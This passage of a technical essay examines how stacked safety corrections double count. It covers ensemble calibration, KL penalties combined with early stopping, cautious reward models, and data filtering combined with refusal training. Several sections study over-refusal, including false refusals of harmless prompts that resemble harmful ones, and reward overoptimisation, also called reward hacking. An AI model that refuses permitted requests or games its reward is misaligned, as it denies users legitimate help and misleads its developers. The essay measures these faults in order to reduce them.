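When members disagree, the variance is positive, so averaging always lowers D. This helps if the members are overconfident, which is why ensembles are known for improving calibration. If the members are already calibrated, averaging makes the ensemble underconfident.

### Softening only where it is needed

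Wen and colleagues' fix, CAMixup, compares the model's accuracy with its confidence on held-out images of each class after every pass through the training data. It then applies mixup to a class during the next pass unless the model is underconfident on that class. On CIFAR-10, the rule applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of passes and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. Like the learned sampler that Ren and colleagues used for class imbalance, CAMixup sets the size of one correction after measuring the effect of the others.

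It kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy and gave BatchEnsemble a lower ECE than it had without mixup. But the ECE of deep ensembles remained more than twice as high as without mixup.

The extra softening helped on unfamiliar inputs. When Wen and colleagues added noise, blur and other corruption to the CIFAR-100 test images, the BatchEnsemble without mixup became overconfident, with an average ECE of 19.1%. Mixup cut this to 8.8%, and CAMixup to 8.9%. Safety classifiers also face unfamiliar inputs, such as new jailbreaks, so testing calibration only on ordinary traffic could lead engineers to remove softening that the classifiers need for those inputs.

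### Compressed scores and shifted scores

Softening labels and averaging ensembles pull scores toward 0.5, whereas applying a class weight twice shifts them all in the same direction. The table compares a classifier whose log-odds have been halved with one in which a leftover class weight multiplies the odds by 9.

| True probability of harm | Score with log-odds halved | Score with odds multiplied by 9 |
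|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.999 |

The effect of compression depends on the threshold. At 0.5, compression changes no decisions. At 0.2, the compressed classifier blocks every request with more than a 6% chance of harm, which means more false refusals than its developers intended. At 0.9, it lets through requests that are up to 98.8% likely to be harmful. An upward shift in scores, by contrast, causes more blocking at every threshold.

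Temperature scaling multiplies all log-odds by the same number, so it can undo compression but not a shift, since a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Correcting both takes a slope and an intercept, as in Platt scaling, which fits a × score + b. Auditors can also use the fitted slope as a diagnostic. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers, includes temperature scaling as a baseline for compression and contextual calibration as a baseline for shifts. Contextual calibration gives the classifier a meaningless input such as "N/A", measures its bias toward "safe" or "unsafe", and cancels that bias.

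Even for compression, a single temperature may be only an approximate fix. With two classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, a model that fits its targets perfectly outputs 0.1 + 0.8p when the true probability is p. Smoothing therefore turns 0.9 into 0.82, which divides the log-odds by 1.4, and 0.99 into 0.89, which divides them by 2.2.

### Fitting the temperature last

The two-classifier example shows why it matters whether engineers fit a temperature before or after averaging. Softened labels and averaging together produced a score of 0.67 when the true probability was 0.94. A temperature of 0.25 fitted to the average would correct this completely. If engineers instead fitted a temperature to each model before averaging, they would choose 0.5, which restores each model's score to 0.8. The average would then also be 0.8, because temperatures fitted before averaging can't correct the error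 that averaging adds.

Rahaman and Thiery measured calibration on the full CIFAR-100 dataset, without mixup. Individual networks had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.8%, and averaging them reduced it to 5.9%. Temperature scaling each network separately lowered the individual networks' ECE to 2.1%, but averaging the scaled networks raised it to 13.2%. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature gave 3.4%. The ensemble's accuracy was 78.4% in every case. The rise to 13.2% came from double counting, because scaling had already removed the networks' overconfidence and averaging corrected for it again.

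They also tested mixup, using only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A single network had an ECE of 20.7% without mixup and 7.0% with it. An ensemble of 30 networks trained with mixup had an ECE of 13.9%, and fitting a temperature to its output cut that to 3.3%.

Engineers can also apply a temperature inside the ensemble, as long as they choose it by looking at the ensemble's output. Rahaman and Thiery applied one shared temperature to every member and chose the value that made the averaged probabilities most accurate. This worked about as well as applying the temperature after averaging. It left the individual members slightly overconfident, which the averaging then offset. Because the temperature depends on the ensemble's output, adding a member or changing the training labels calls for a new one. A good fit on familiar data also does not guarantee a good fit on unfamiliar data. Wen and colleagues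 found that temperature scaling improved CAMixup's calibration on ordinary test images but not on corrupted ones.

### Calibration of safety classifiers

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six older general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, with ECEs from 13% to 37%. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and applying them cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Four dedicated safety classifiers did better, with an average ECE of 13% on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their known training data. Hu also cites an audit by Liu and colleagues (2025) that found dedicated classifiers to be overconfident.

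The temperature of 9.0 is for Llama-3.1-8B, whose main fault seems to be scores that are too high overall rather than too extreme. It was right only 54% of the time, and a temperature can only match its confidence to that accuracy by pulling every score towards 0.5. This lowered its ECE, but the model flagged 85% of harmless items both before and after.

Other researchers have tried to improve calibration during training. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a classifier that compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", instead of predicting a one-word verdict. Its average ECE was 8.8%, against 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, a leading conventional classifier. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that robustness training cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40%, although the larger model's ECE remained above 20%.

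None of these results demonstrates compounding underconfidence, which would show up as a best temperature below 1. Rahaman and Thiery consistently found such temperatures for their image ensembles, whereas all of Hu's were well above 1. But Hu deliberately studied single models, and so did not test the combination that caused underconfidence in images.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that instruction tuning made calibration significantly worse and that label smoothing helped, but they noted that developers had not widely adopted it for fine-tuning. If developers adopt it and then average several classifiers, they could reproduce Wen and colleagues' result. *ProbGuard* (2026) already trains a safety classifier on graded risk targets. Such targets may be less prone to overshooting than mixup if they reflect real uncertainty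 about a request, but averaging several of these classifiers would still lower confidence.

### Reward-model ensembles

Reward model researchers often use ensembles, treating disagreement between members as a warning that a score is unreliable. Calibration matters because the scores drive training. *SWE-RM* (2025) shows that a calibrated reward model introduces no systematic bias into the expected reinforcement learning update, while a miscalibrated one distorts it. Compressed scores would understate the difference between good and bad answers.

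Published calibration errors vary widely. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 26.7% to 5.2% with new training methods. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.8% after Platt scaling fitted to the final score difference between two answers.

The closest test of ensembles is *RewardUQ* (2026), which compared several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. The methods had expected calibration errors below 10%. Smaller models gave many probabilities near 0.5 but were slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from 0.5, whereas compounding would make them underconfident.

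This is weak evidence that reward-model ensembles are immune. The ensembles averaged rewards, which act like log-odds, and this usually lowers confidence less than averaging probabilities does. For example, averaging 0.99 and 0.6 as log-odds gives 0.92, while averaging them as probabilities gives 0.8. The researchers also rejected settings whose ECE exceeded 5% on validation data before choosing among the rest, which would probably have removed any badly underconfident ensembles.

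## KL penalties combined with early stopping

Even a well-calibrated reward model makes mistakes that training can exploit. The proxy reward, the score that training maximises, becomes a worse guide to what developers want as the model moves away from the kind of answers the reward model learned from. The KL penalty and early stopping, which ends training before the scores have levelled off, both correct for this problem by limiting how far the model moves. If a team sets each one as if it were the only limit, the model moves less than the team intended.

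A derivation gives the size of the shortfall in an idealised case. The experiments below come from summarisation, instruction following, mathematics and small simulated worlds. None comes from a safety pipeline, and few vary two limits at once.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL-penalised objective, the average of r(x, y) minus β times the KL from the reference model, has a simple optimum for each prompt x:

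π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for r and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every model, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

Under the formula, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp((r₁ − r₂) ÷ β). Suppose a model refuses 20% of some class of requests, every refusal scores 0.2 more than every other answer, and β is 0.1. The odds of refusal rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, so the model ends up refusing 65% of these requests.

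We can call 1/β, the number that multiplies the reward in the exponent, the strength of the training. It has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero.

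### Stopping partway

Early stopping needs a description of how the model gets to the optimum. Take a model that is just a table, with a separate adjustable probability for every answer, and train it in tiny steps along the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities. The log-probability of each answer then changes at a rate equal to its penalised reward minus the average penalised reward:

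d/dt log π_t(y) = r(y) − β log(π_t(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) − average

At every moment the solution is the reference model multiplied by exp(s · r), with a strength s that grows over time. Substituting this gives ds/dt = 1 − βs. Training starts with s at zero, so

s(t) = (1 − e^(−βt)) ÷ β

Without a KL penalty, stopping at time t gives a strength of s = t. With the penalty and no early stopping, s levels off at 1/β.

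Suppose a team decides on a strength of 10. One engineer sets β = 0.1 and another stops training at t = 10, each of which would be enough alone. With both in place, the strength is 10 × (1 − e⁻¹), or about 6.3.

To turn this into reward, assume that the proxy reward is normally distributed under the reference model with standard deviation σ. Multiplying by exp(s · r) leaves the spread unchanged and raises the mean by sσ², at a cost of s²σ²/2 in KL. With σ = 0.5, the results are:

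| Limits in place | Strength | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at t = 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Penalty of β = 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Both | 6.3 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Both, resized (β = 0.05, t = 13.9) | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

KL is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The gain can also be written as σ√(2 · KL), so it depends on both how much the reward varies between answers (σ) and the distance allowed (KL). *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026), a paper on training models to use tools, proves a similar result for small KL budgets.

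The two corrections only partly add together. Two penalties of 0.1 would add up to 0.2 and give a strength of 5, whereas one such penalty and a stop of matching size give 6.3. Combined strength falls furthest below what the stricter limit gives alone when the two limits match. With β still at 0.1, stopping at t = 30 gives 9.5, close to what the penalty gives alone, and stopping at t = 3 gives 2.6, close to what the stop gives alone. Two teams that each set a limit to solve the whole problem will tend to choose matching limits.

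In the refusal example, both limits together would multiply the odds by 3.5 instead of 7.4, and the model would refuse 47% of the requests instead of 65%. So stacking limits on drift can leave a model refusing too little. If the reward favoured helpful answers, the same shortfall would leave it refusing too much.

All of these results are derived mathematically. A real network shares its parameters between answers, learns from noisy samples and uses a different optimiser, so t is not simply a count of training steps. The value 6.3 indicates the direction and rough size of the effect, but it shouldn't be used as a setting.

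### Stopping on a KL budget or a validation score

The calculation assumed that training stops at a fixed time. Many teams instead stop when the KL divergence from the reference model reaches a budget, and this rule combines differently with a KL penalty.

In the idealised case, the penalised and unpenalised runs pass through the same sequence of models at different speeds. A KL budget of 8 nats corresponds to a strength of 8. An unpenalised run reaches it at t = 8 and a run with β = 0.1 reaches it at t = 16.1, but both stop at the same model, so the penalty only slows the run. If the budget is 20 nats, the penalised run levels off at 12.5 nats and never triggers the stop. In both cases, the stricter limit determines the final model and the other has no effect on it. An auditor can tell which limit applied by comparing the planned KL with the KL the run reached.

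Choosing the stopping time from validation results need not double count either, provided that the team does so with the penalty switched on and measures something closer to true quality than the proxy reward. If quality peaks at a strength of 8, the team will see the peak at t = 16.1 and stop there. The team double counts if it finds the best stopping time in an unpenalised run, t = 8, and reuses it after adding the penalty, which gives a strength of 5.5 instead of 8.

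Validation can't correct a penalty that is too large. If quality peaks at a strength of 12, a run with β = 0.1 never reaches that peak. The validation score rises and then flattens, which looks like ordinary convergence.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of combination in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open language model, on general instructions, and used the win rate during training to decide when to stop. For each size they also searched for the best penalty. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

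| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| Early stopping only | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Early stopping and KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |

Adding the KL penalty to early stopping helped at every size, so tuning the two together caused no visible double counting. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the penalty, because the researchers tried two to five penalty values and reported the best. The judge, GPT-4.1-Nano, was also not independent, because it had supplied the preference labels for the reward model.

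### True reward at a given distance

The best-known evidence that a KL penalty and early stopping do the same job comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every point of many training runs, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the true score.

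The proxy score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as the idealised derivation predicts.

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a language model and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made the true score level off sooner, but it did not change the score the model reached at a given KL divergence from its starting point. They therefore compare the penalty's effect on the true score to that of early stopping.

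If this holds generally, combining a KL penalty with early stopping reduces how far the model moves from its starting point but does not change its quality at a given distance. Loosening either limit and training for longer should then recover the lost distance, which is much easier than undoing two rounds of refusal training.

Their fitted curve allows a rough estimate of the cost. With d as the square root of KL, they found

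true reward = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. If D is the distance at which the true reward peaks, a model at distance ρD gets a fraction ρ(1 − log ρ) of the peak. Suppose each limit alone would have stopped the model exactly at the peak. In the example above, using both cuts KL from 12.5 to 5 nats, so ρ is 0.63 and the model keeps 92% of the best true reward. Overshooting the peak by the same factor would leave only 86%. Stacked limits on drift are therefore a fairly cheap mistake near the peak, and if each limit alone was too loose, using both may even improve the model. This estimate joins an idealised ratio to a curve from one experimental set-up, so the percentages are only illustrative.

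At the same KL, penalised runs had a higher proxy score than unpenalised runs but no more true reward, so the gap between proxy score and true reward was larger. In the idealised derivation, both would have had the same proxy score. The difference may arise because unpenalised training also makes changes that add KL without affecting the proxy score or the true reward, and the penalty discourages these changes.

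Whatever the cause, the larger gap matters for a team that stops at a target proxy score. With the penalty on, the model reaches the target at a smaller KL. If the true score is still rising at that point, the team gets a lower true score than an unpenalised run would have given at the same target, and nothing unusual appears in the training log.

Gao and colleagues warned that their result on the penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They also noted that the synthetic set-up may not carry over to human judgements, for instance because reward models tend to resemble one another. Ackermann and colleagues' results support the caution. Adding the penalty to runs that already had a well-chosen stop gained between 4 and 9 points, when it should have gained little or nothing if the penalty only stopped training early.

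### The price of a cautious stop

Even a single limit on training can sacrifice a lot of performance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) derives a stopping rule that provably prevents the true reward from falling as the proxy rises. The rule needs an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which measures how much they disagree. Training stops once the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times the size of the reward.

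The early-stopping rule was tested in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, with 30,400 combinations of settings. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It loses reward because it stops training as soon as any true reward consistent with the bound would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising.

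Setting the bound too high keeps the guarantee but stops training even sooner, while setting it too low removes the guarantee. An engineer who is unsure will therefore tend to set it high, and may then add a KL penalty because of the same uncertainty.

Karwowski and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty combined with early stopping. In one version of their experiment, they traced the path of training by gradually weakening a bonus for random behaviour, which is mathematically the same as a KL penalty towards a model that picks actions at random. Stopping early on that path means choosing a larger penalty. The 10% to 44% loss therefore comes from one cautious limit in toy problems, and it is weak evidence of how much would be lost with two in a language model.

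Developers also limit drift because reinforcement learning makes models forget skills from pretraining, a loss known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared early stopping, penalties on parameter changes and several other remedies on a model with 3 billion parameters. Each reduced forgetting but also reduced the reward. Averaging the parameters from before and after training gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others, and comparing averaging with a KL penalty led to similar conclusions.

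They tested these remedies as alternatives, but a pipeline could easily contain several. One team might add a KL penalty to prevent reward exploitation, and another might stop training early to prevent forgetting. Their records would list two corrections for two problems, even though both work by keeping the model close to where it started. The stricter of the two requirements should determine how far the model can move, and applying both corrections at full strength would restrict it more than that.

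### Limits on a single update

Clipping and per-update KL monitors measure how far the model has moved from a recent version of itself rather than from the reference model. In PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, that version is the one that generated the current batch, and clipping takes effect once an answer's probability has changed by more than a set limit, often 20%.

Limits on KL from a recent model control how fast the model changes but don't determine where it ends up, because the recent model moves along with training. Suppose each update may add at most 0.01 nats of KL relative to the previous model. In the idealised case where every update pushes in the same direction, the distances add and KL grows with the square of the total distance, so 100 updates can take the model 100 nats from its reference. If the updates pointed in random directions, the total would be about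 1 nat.

When training stops after a fixed number of steps, limiting its speed also limits how far it goes. If tighter clipping halves the speed, a run that should have reached t = 10 reaches only t = 5. With β = 0.1, the strength is then 3.9, well below the 6.3 that the penalty and early stopping give without the tighter clipping. A stopping time is therefore valid only for the clipping range and learning rate the team used when choosing it.

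Gao and colleagues noticed that PPO's built-in limit on policy changes made KL from the starting model grow much more slowly. It also seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they didn't know why. Even their runs without an explicit penalty therefore had one limit on drift, so their experiments compare one limit with two.

### Resetting or dropping the penalty

Developers' use of KL penalties varies with the type of reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL penalty towards a reference model as the most popular control, used in most implementations of training on human feedback as of 2026. Many developers have dropped the penalty where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Ackermann and colleagues cite the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and say the Kimi team kept it for stability.

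Their own experiments show why the type of reward matters. They trained Qwen models on school math problems, first with a program that checked the answers and then with a small language model as the judge. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Program | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Language model judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 |
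| Language model judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With the program, the penalty had little to correct, and the smaller model lost 8 points with it on. The larger model's accuracy collapsed with the judge unless the penalty was on. In the smaller model's unpenalised run with the judge, accuracy peaked early while the judge's scores kept rising, so stopping at the peak would have avoided some of the damage. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the penalty in these experiments, and a weaker one might have caused a smaller loss.

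Other developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. Each reset lets the model move away again, so the strengths add. If training converges before every reset, then after k phases

π_k ∝ π_ref × exp(k · r ÷ β)

which is the optimum for a single phase with a penalty of β/k. The same sum applies when a developer uses one reward in two successive stages and takes the first stage's output as the reference for the second. Anyone reading a configuration file with β = 0.3 and five such phases should therefore interpret it as a penalty of 0.06 towards the original model.

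Ackermann and colleagues checked this equivalence on a summarisation task, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, as Gao and colleagues had done. Runs with resets and runs with a correspondingly weaker penalty reached similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. On Pythia 1B, another small open model, the win rate against reference summaries was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty. Resets raised the win rate by 8 and 16 points on two other models and lowered it by half a point on a fourth. Gradually weakening the penalty towards the original reference did better than a fixed penalty but worse than resets.

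The formula predicts the proxy reward reasonably well but does not predict the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to long phases letting the model settle where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward, and where reward models are more accurate. They found that the improvement came mostly after the proxy reward had stopped rising, and that more steps between resets generally worked better. A team that used resets and stopped each phase when the proxy reward levelled off would probably lose much of the benefit.

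Resets are also an exception to the idea that limits on drift affect only how far a model moves from its starting point. At the same KL from the starting model, resets gave a higher true reward than any fixed penalty tested.

### Cautious reward models

A KL penalty doesn't make the reward more accurate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge, since the policy still maximises a faulty reward, only within a smaller region. The paper recommends correcting the reward itself. But a team that adopts a more cautious reward model and keeps the old penalty has again corrected twice for the same errors.

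In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary reward model and a pessimistic one, each with and without a KL penalty. To make the pessimistic model, they trained the ordinary one further to give low scores to the answers it scored highest out of 64, while still agreeing with the human preference data. This removes high scores that the data don't support. They then trained Pythia 1B to summarise posts under each of the four combinations, and a larger language model judged the results against human-written summaries.

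| Corrections | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| KL penalty | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Cautious reward model | 40.8% | 114.0 |
| Both | 36.0% | 11.6 |

The model won 25.6% of comparisons before reinforcement learning. Either correction alone raised its win rate by about 15 points, but both together raised it by only about 10, roughly a third less. Xu and colleagues call this over-pessimism. Their result is the most direct measurement of double counting in language model training among the experiments discussed here, although it covers one small model and one task, and they give no error bars.

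This case also differs from combining a penalty with early stopping. The run with both corrections moved slightly further from the reference than the run with the penalty alone, but did 4 points worse. Changing the reward changes both the direction and the distance the model moves, so the loss here did not come only from stopping short.

Resizing the KL penalty can avoid double counting. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models and combined their scores cautiously in two ways. One used the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracted a term for disagreement between the models from the average score. In PPO training, both methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model and a quarter of the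 training labels deliberately wrong, the penalty had to be 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

The ensemble and the penalty thus complemented each other when the penalty was the right size, which was a twentieth of what it needed to be without the ensemble. A team that had settled on 0.2 for one reward model and later switched to an ensemble would get no warning that the penalty was now too large. The cautious ensembles did at least as well as the average single reward model at every penalty tested, so the switch would look harmless or even beneficial. The team would have to search over penalties again to find out how much performance it was losing with the old setting.

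Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, give a reason why these corrections interfere. A KL penalty ignores where the reward model is reliable, so it also penalises moving towards good answers that the reward model scores accurately. They argue that ensembles likewise lower the scores of some familiar answers as well as unfamiliar ones. Their alternative penalises only answers containing a word or word fragment that is implausible at that point, given the reward model's training data. In their tests, the reward model agreed with the stand-in for true reward on 75.9% of comparisons involving answers without any such word or fragment, and on 58.1% of comparisons involving answers with one.

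## Data filtering combined with refusal training

Data filtering and refusal training both change the examples a model learns from, unlike limits on drift. Filtering removes text, which affects what the model knows and which harmless answers it has seen on a sensitive topic. Refusal training adds requests paired with refusals, which affects how the model responds. The two steps can therefore complement each other, but they can also double count, because removing answers and adding refusals both raise the share of refusals in the data.

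That share is easy to calculate, but its effect on a trained model is harder to predict. Most experiments that combined data filtering with refusal training measured knowledge, toxic language or successful attacks, and only a few counted false refusals.

### What each step changes

Filtering pretraining text limits what a model can learn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text on dual-use biology, which could help with either medicine or weapons. A list of keywords flagged 8.4% of pretraining documents. The strong filter discarded every flagged document. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the final phase of pretraining to a classifier, which judged almost half of them safe and let them back in.

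Classifiers also flag a lot of harmless text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) audited a published safety classifier by having a stronger language model rescore documents the classifier had flagged. Of 975 documents that the classifier had put in the most severe category, the stronger model agreed with that rating for 2.7% and judged 61% harmless. The false alarms included source code and safety data sheets, which tell people how to handle dangerous chemicals. Removing such documents leaves fewer harmless texts about hazards in the training data.

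Removing example conversations from the fine-tuning data mostly takes away demonstrations of how to answer, because the model already knows the subject from pretraining.

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place too. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text and then taught it to refuse harmful requests. At first it complied with almost none of them, but after further training on school maths problems it complied with 38.8%.

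A pretraining filter has a different weakness, which is that a model may still try to answer questions it lacks the knowledge for. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models trained with most medical text filtered out answered health questions with confident nonsense. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Refusal training can teach such a model to decline instead.

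### Refusal shares in fine-tuning data

Suppose the fine-tuning data contain 1,000 requests on one topic, 900 with answers and 100 with refusals. One team decides the model is too willing to help with this topic and filters out 600 of the answered examples. Another team sees the same problem and adds 500 refusals.

| Fine-tuning data | Answered | Refused | Share refused | Odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
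| Original | 900 | 100 | 10% | 0.11 |
| Filter only | 300 | 100 | 25% | 0.33 |
| Added refusals only | 900 | 600 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Both | 300 | 600 | 67% | 2.00 |

The filter triples the odds of a refusal in the data and the added refusals multiply them by 6, so the two steps together multiply the odds by 18. If the second team wanted a refusal share of 40%, it needed only 200 refusals alongside the 300 remaining answers, and should have added 100 refusals to the filtered data instead of 500.

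The table doesn't show which answers the filter removed. Suppose 200 of the original 900 answers were harmful and the filter caught all of them. In that case, it also removed 400 of the 700 harmless answers, and those 700 were the model's only examples of when to help with this topic.

These calculations describe the data, and the model's behaviour need not follow them exactly. A model could learn to refuse only harmful requests from data that are 67% refusals if the examples distinguish harmful from harmless requests clearly enough. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples among 300,000 fine-tuning conversations from zero to 60%. Jailbreaks became much less successful as soon as the data included some safety examples, but increasing the share beyond 5% brought only modest improvements, even though the odds of drawing a safety example rise by a factor of 28 between 5% and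 60%. That result concerns harmful requests and doesn't show how the larger shares affected the model's responses to harmless ones.

### Measuring false refusals

Researchers usually measure false refusals with harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest includes safe questions worded like harmful ones, much as "How do I blow up a balloon?" resembles a question about explosives. OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 machine-generated prompts in ten categories that models commonly reject. It also includes a subset that is difficult even for strong models, and a set of toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

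The prompts in both benchmarks are deliberately difficult, so a 40% refusal rate on either one doesn't mean that a model refuses 40% of harmless requests in ordinary use. The benchmarks are more useful for comparing two versions of a model. Even then, the comparison depends on what counts as a refusal. Searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" takes little compute but can miss an evasive answer.

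Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned several models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the responses to the harmful requests. They used a language model as the judge and counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions when the training responses to harmful requests opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, 71% when they gave only the reason, and 80% when that reason named the specific request. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 6% on two benchmarks.

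The share of safety examples was 20% throughout, yet the rate of false refusals ranged from 61% to 20%. An auditor who counts refusals in the data can therefore estimate only roughly how often the model will refuse.

### Why harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones get refused

A harmful request contains many harmless words and ideas, and refusal training can link those to refusal too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these harmless parts refusal triggers. To find the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only the harmless content. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally.

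The researchers tested these rewritten requests on a version of Llama 3 from which most of the earlier tendency to refuse had been removed. It refused 3.6% of them before refusal training and 100% after training on refusals alone. When the training also included general helpful examples, it still refused 71%. That figure fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the requests to be less similar to the harmful originals.

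They also examined the internal activations of a Llama 2 model after refusal training. The activations for the rewritten requests were closer to those for the everyday prompts it refused than to those for the everyday prompts it answered. This supports their explanation, although a correlation can't show that the similarity caused the refusals.

Xue and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by using the 248 rewritten requests, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. For comparison, they used about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table gives percentages for the Llama 3 model.

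| Test | Before refusal training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School maths problems refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched examples repaired much of the damage with about a ninetieth of the data, but false refusals stayed well above their starting level on everyday and OR-Bench prompts. The examples also weakened the safeguard a little, as the model answered harmful requests more often.

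Refusing 96% of school maths problems is an extreme failure, so this comparison probably overstates the advantage of matched examples over a well-tuned general mix. The reinforcement learning results are more informative. With general examples, the model refused only 6.7% of everyday prompts but 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Matched examples lowered refusals of the hard prompts to 57.1%. General examples can therefore prevent most refusals of ordinary requests while doing little to prevent refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

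This is relevant to the 600 answers that the filter removed in the worked example. A filter for a sensitive topic tends to remove harmless examples that resemble the refused ones, and those examples limit false refusals. Answered questions on an unrelated topic, such as cookery, would not replace them, even if there were thousands. Xue and colleagues didn't test a filter, so this is an inference from their results from adding matched examples.

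### Token filtering followed by refusal training

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* provides the most direct test of refusal training after a pretraining filter. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared an unfiltered model with three kinds of filtering:

- **Document filtering** dropped every document that a classifier labelled as medical.
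- **Loss masking** left medical tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, but the model received no training signal for predicting them.
- **Token removal** also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never read them.

The researchers then gave each model the same refusal training, which taught it to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer general instructions normally. They repeated the training three times per model and tested the models on new questions of both types.

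| Pretraining data | Medical questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Refused about twice as often as by the unfiltered model | No notable rise in refusals |
| Loss masking | Refused slightly less often than by the unfiltered model | No refusals |
| Document filtering | Refused only slightly more often than ordinary questions | Refused almost as often as medical questions |

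The models were meant to refuse every medical question, so the doubling of the refusal rate after token removal was an improvement. The same doubling could be an overshoot for a developer who wanted the model to refuse only some questions. Suppose a developer chose enough refusal data for a model trained on unfiltered text to refuse 30% of questions on a topic, then reused those data after token removal. If the refusal rate doubled to 60%, the odds of refusal would rise by a factor of 3.5 without any added refusal data.

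Document filtering instead caused refusals to spread to questions unrelated to medicine. A test with only medical questions would have missed these false refusals.

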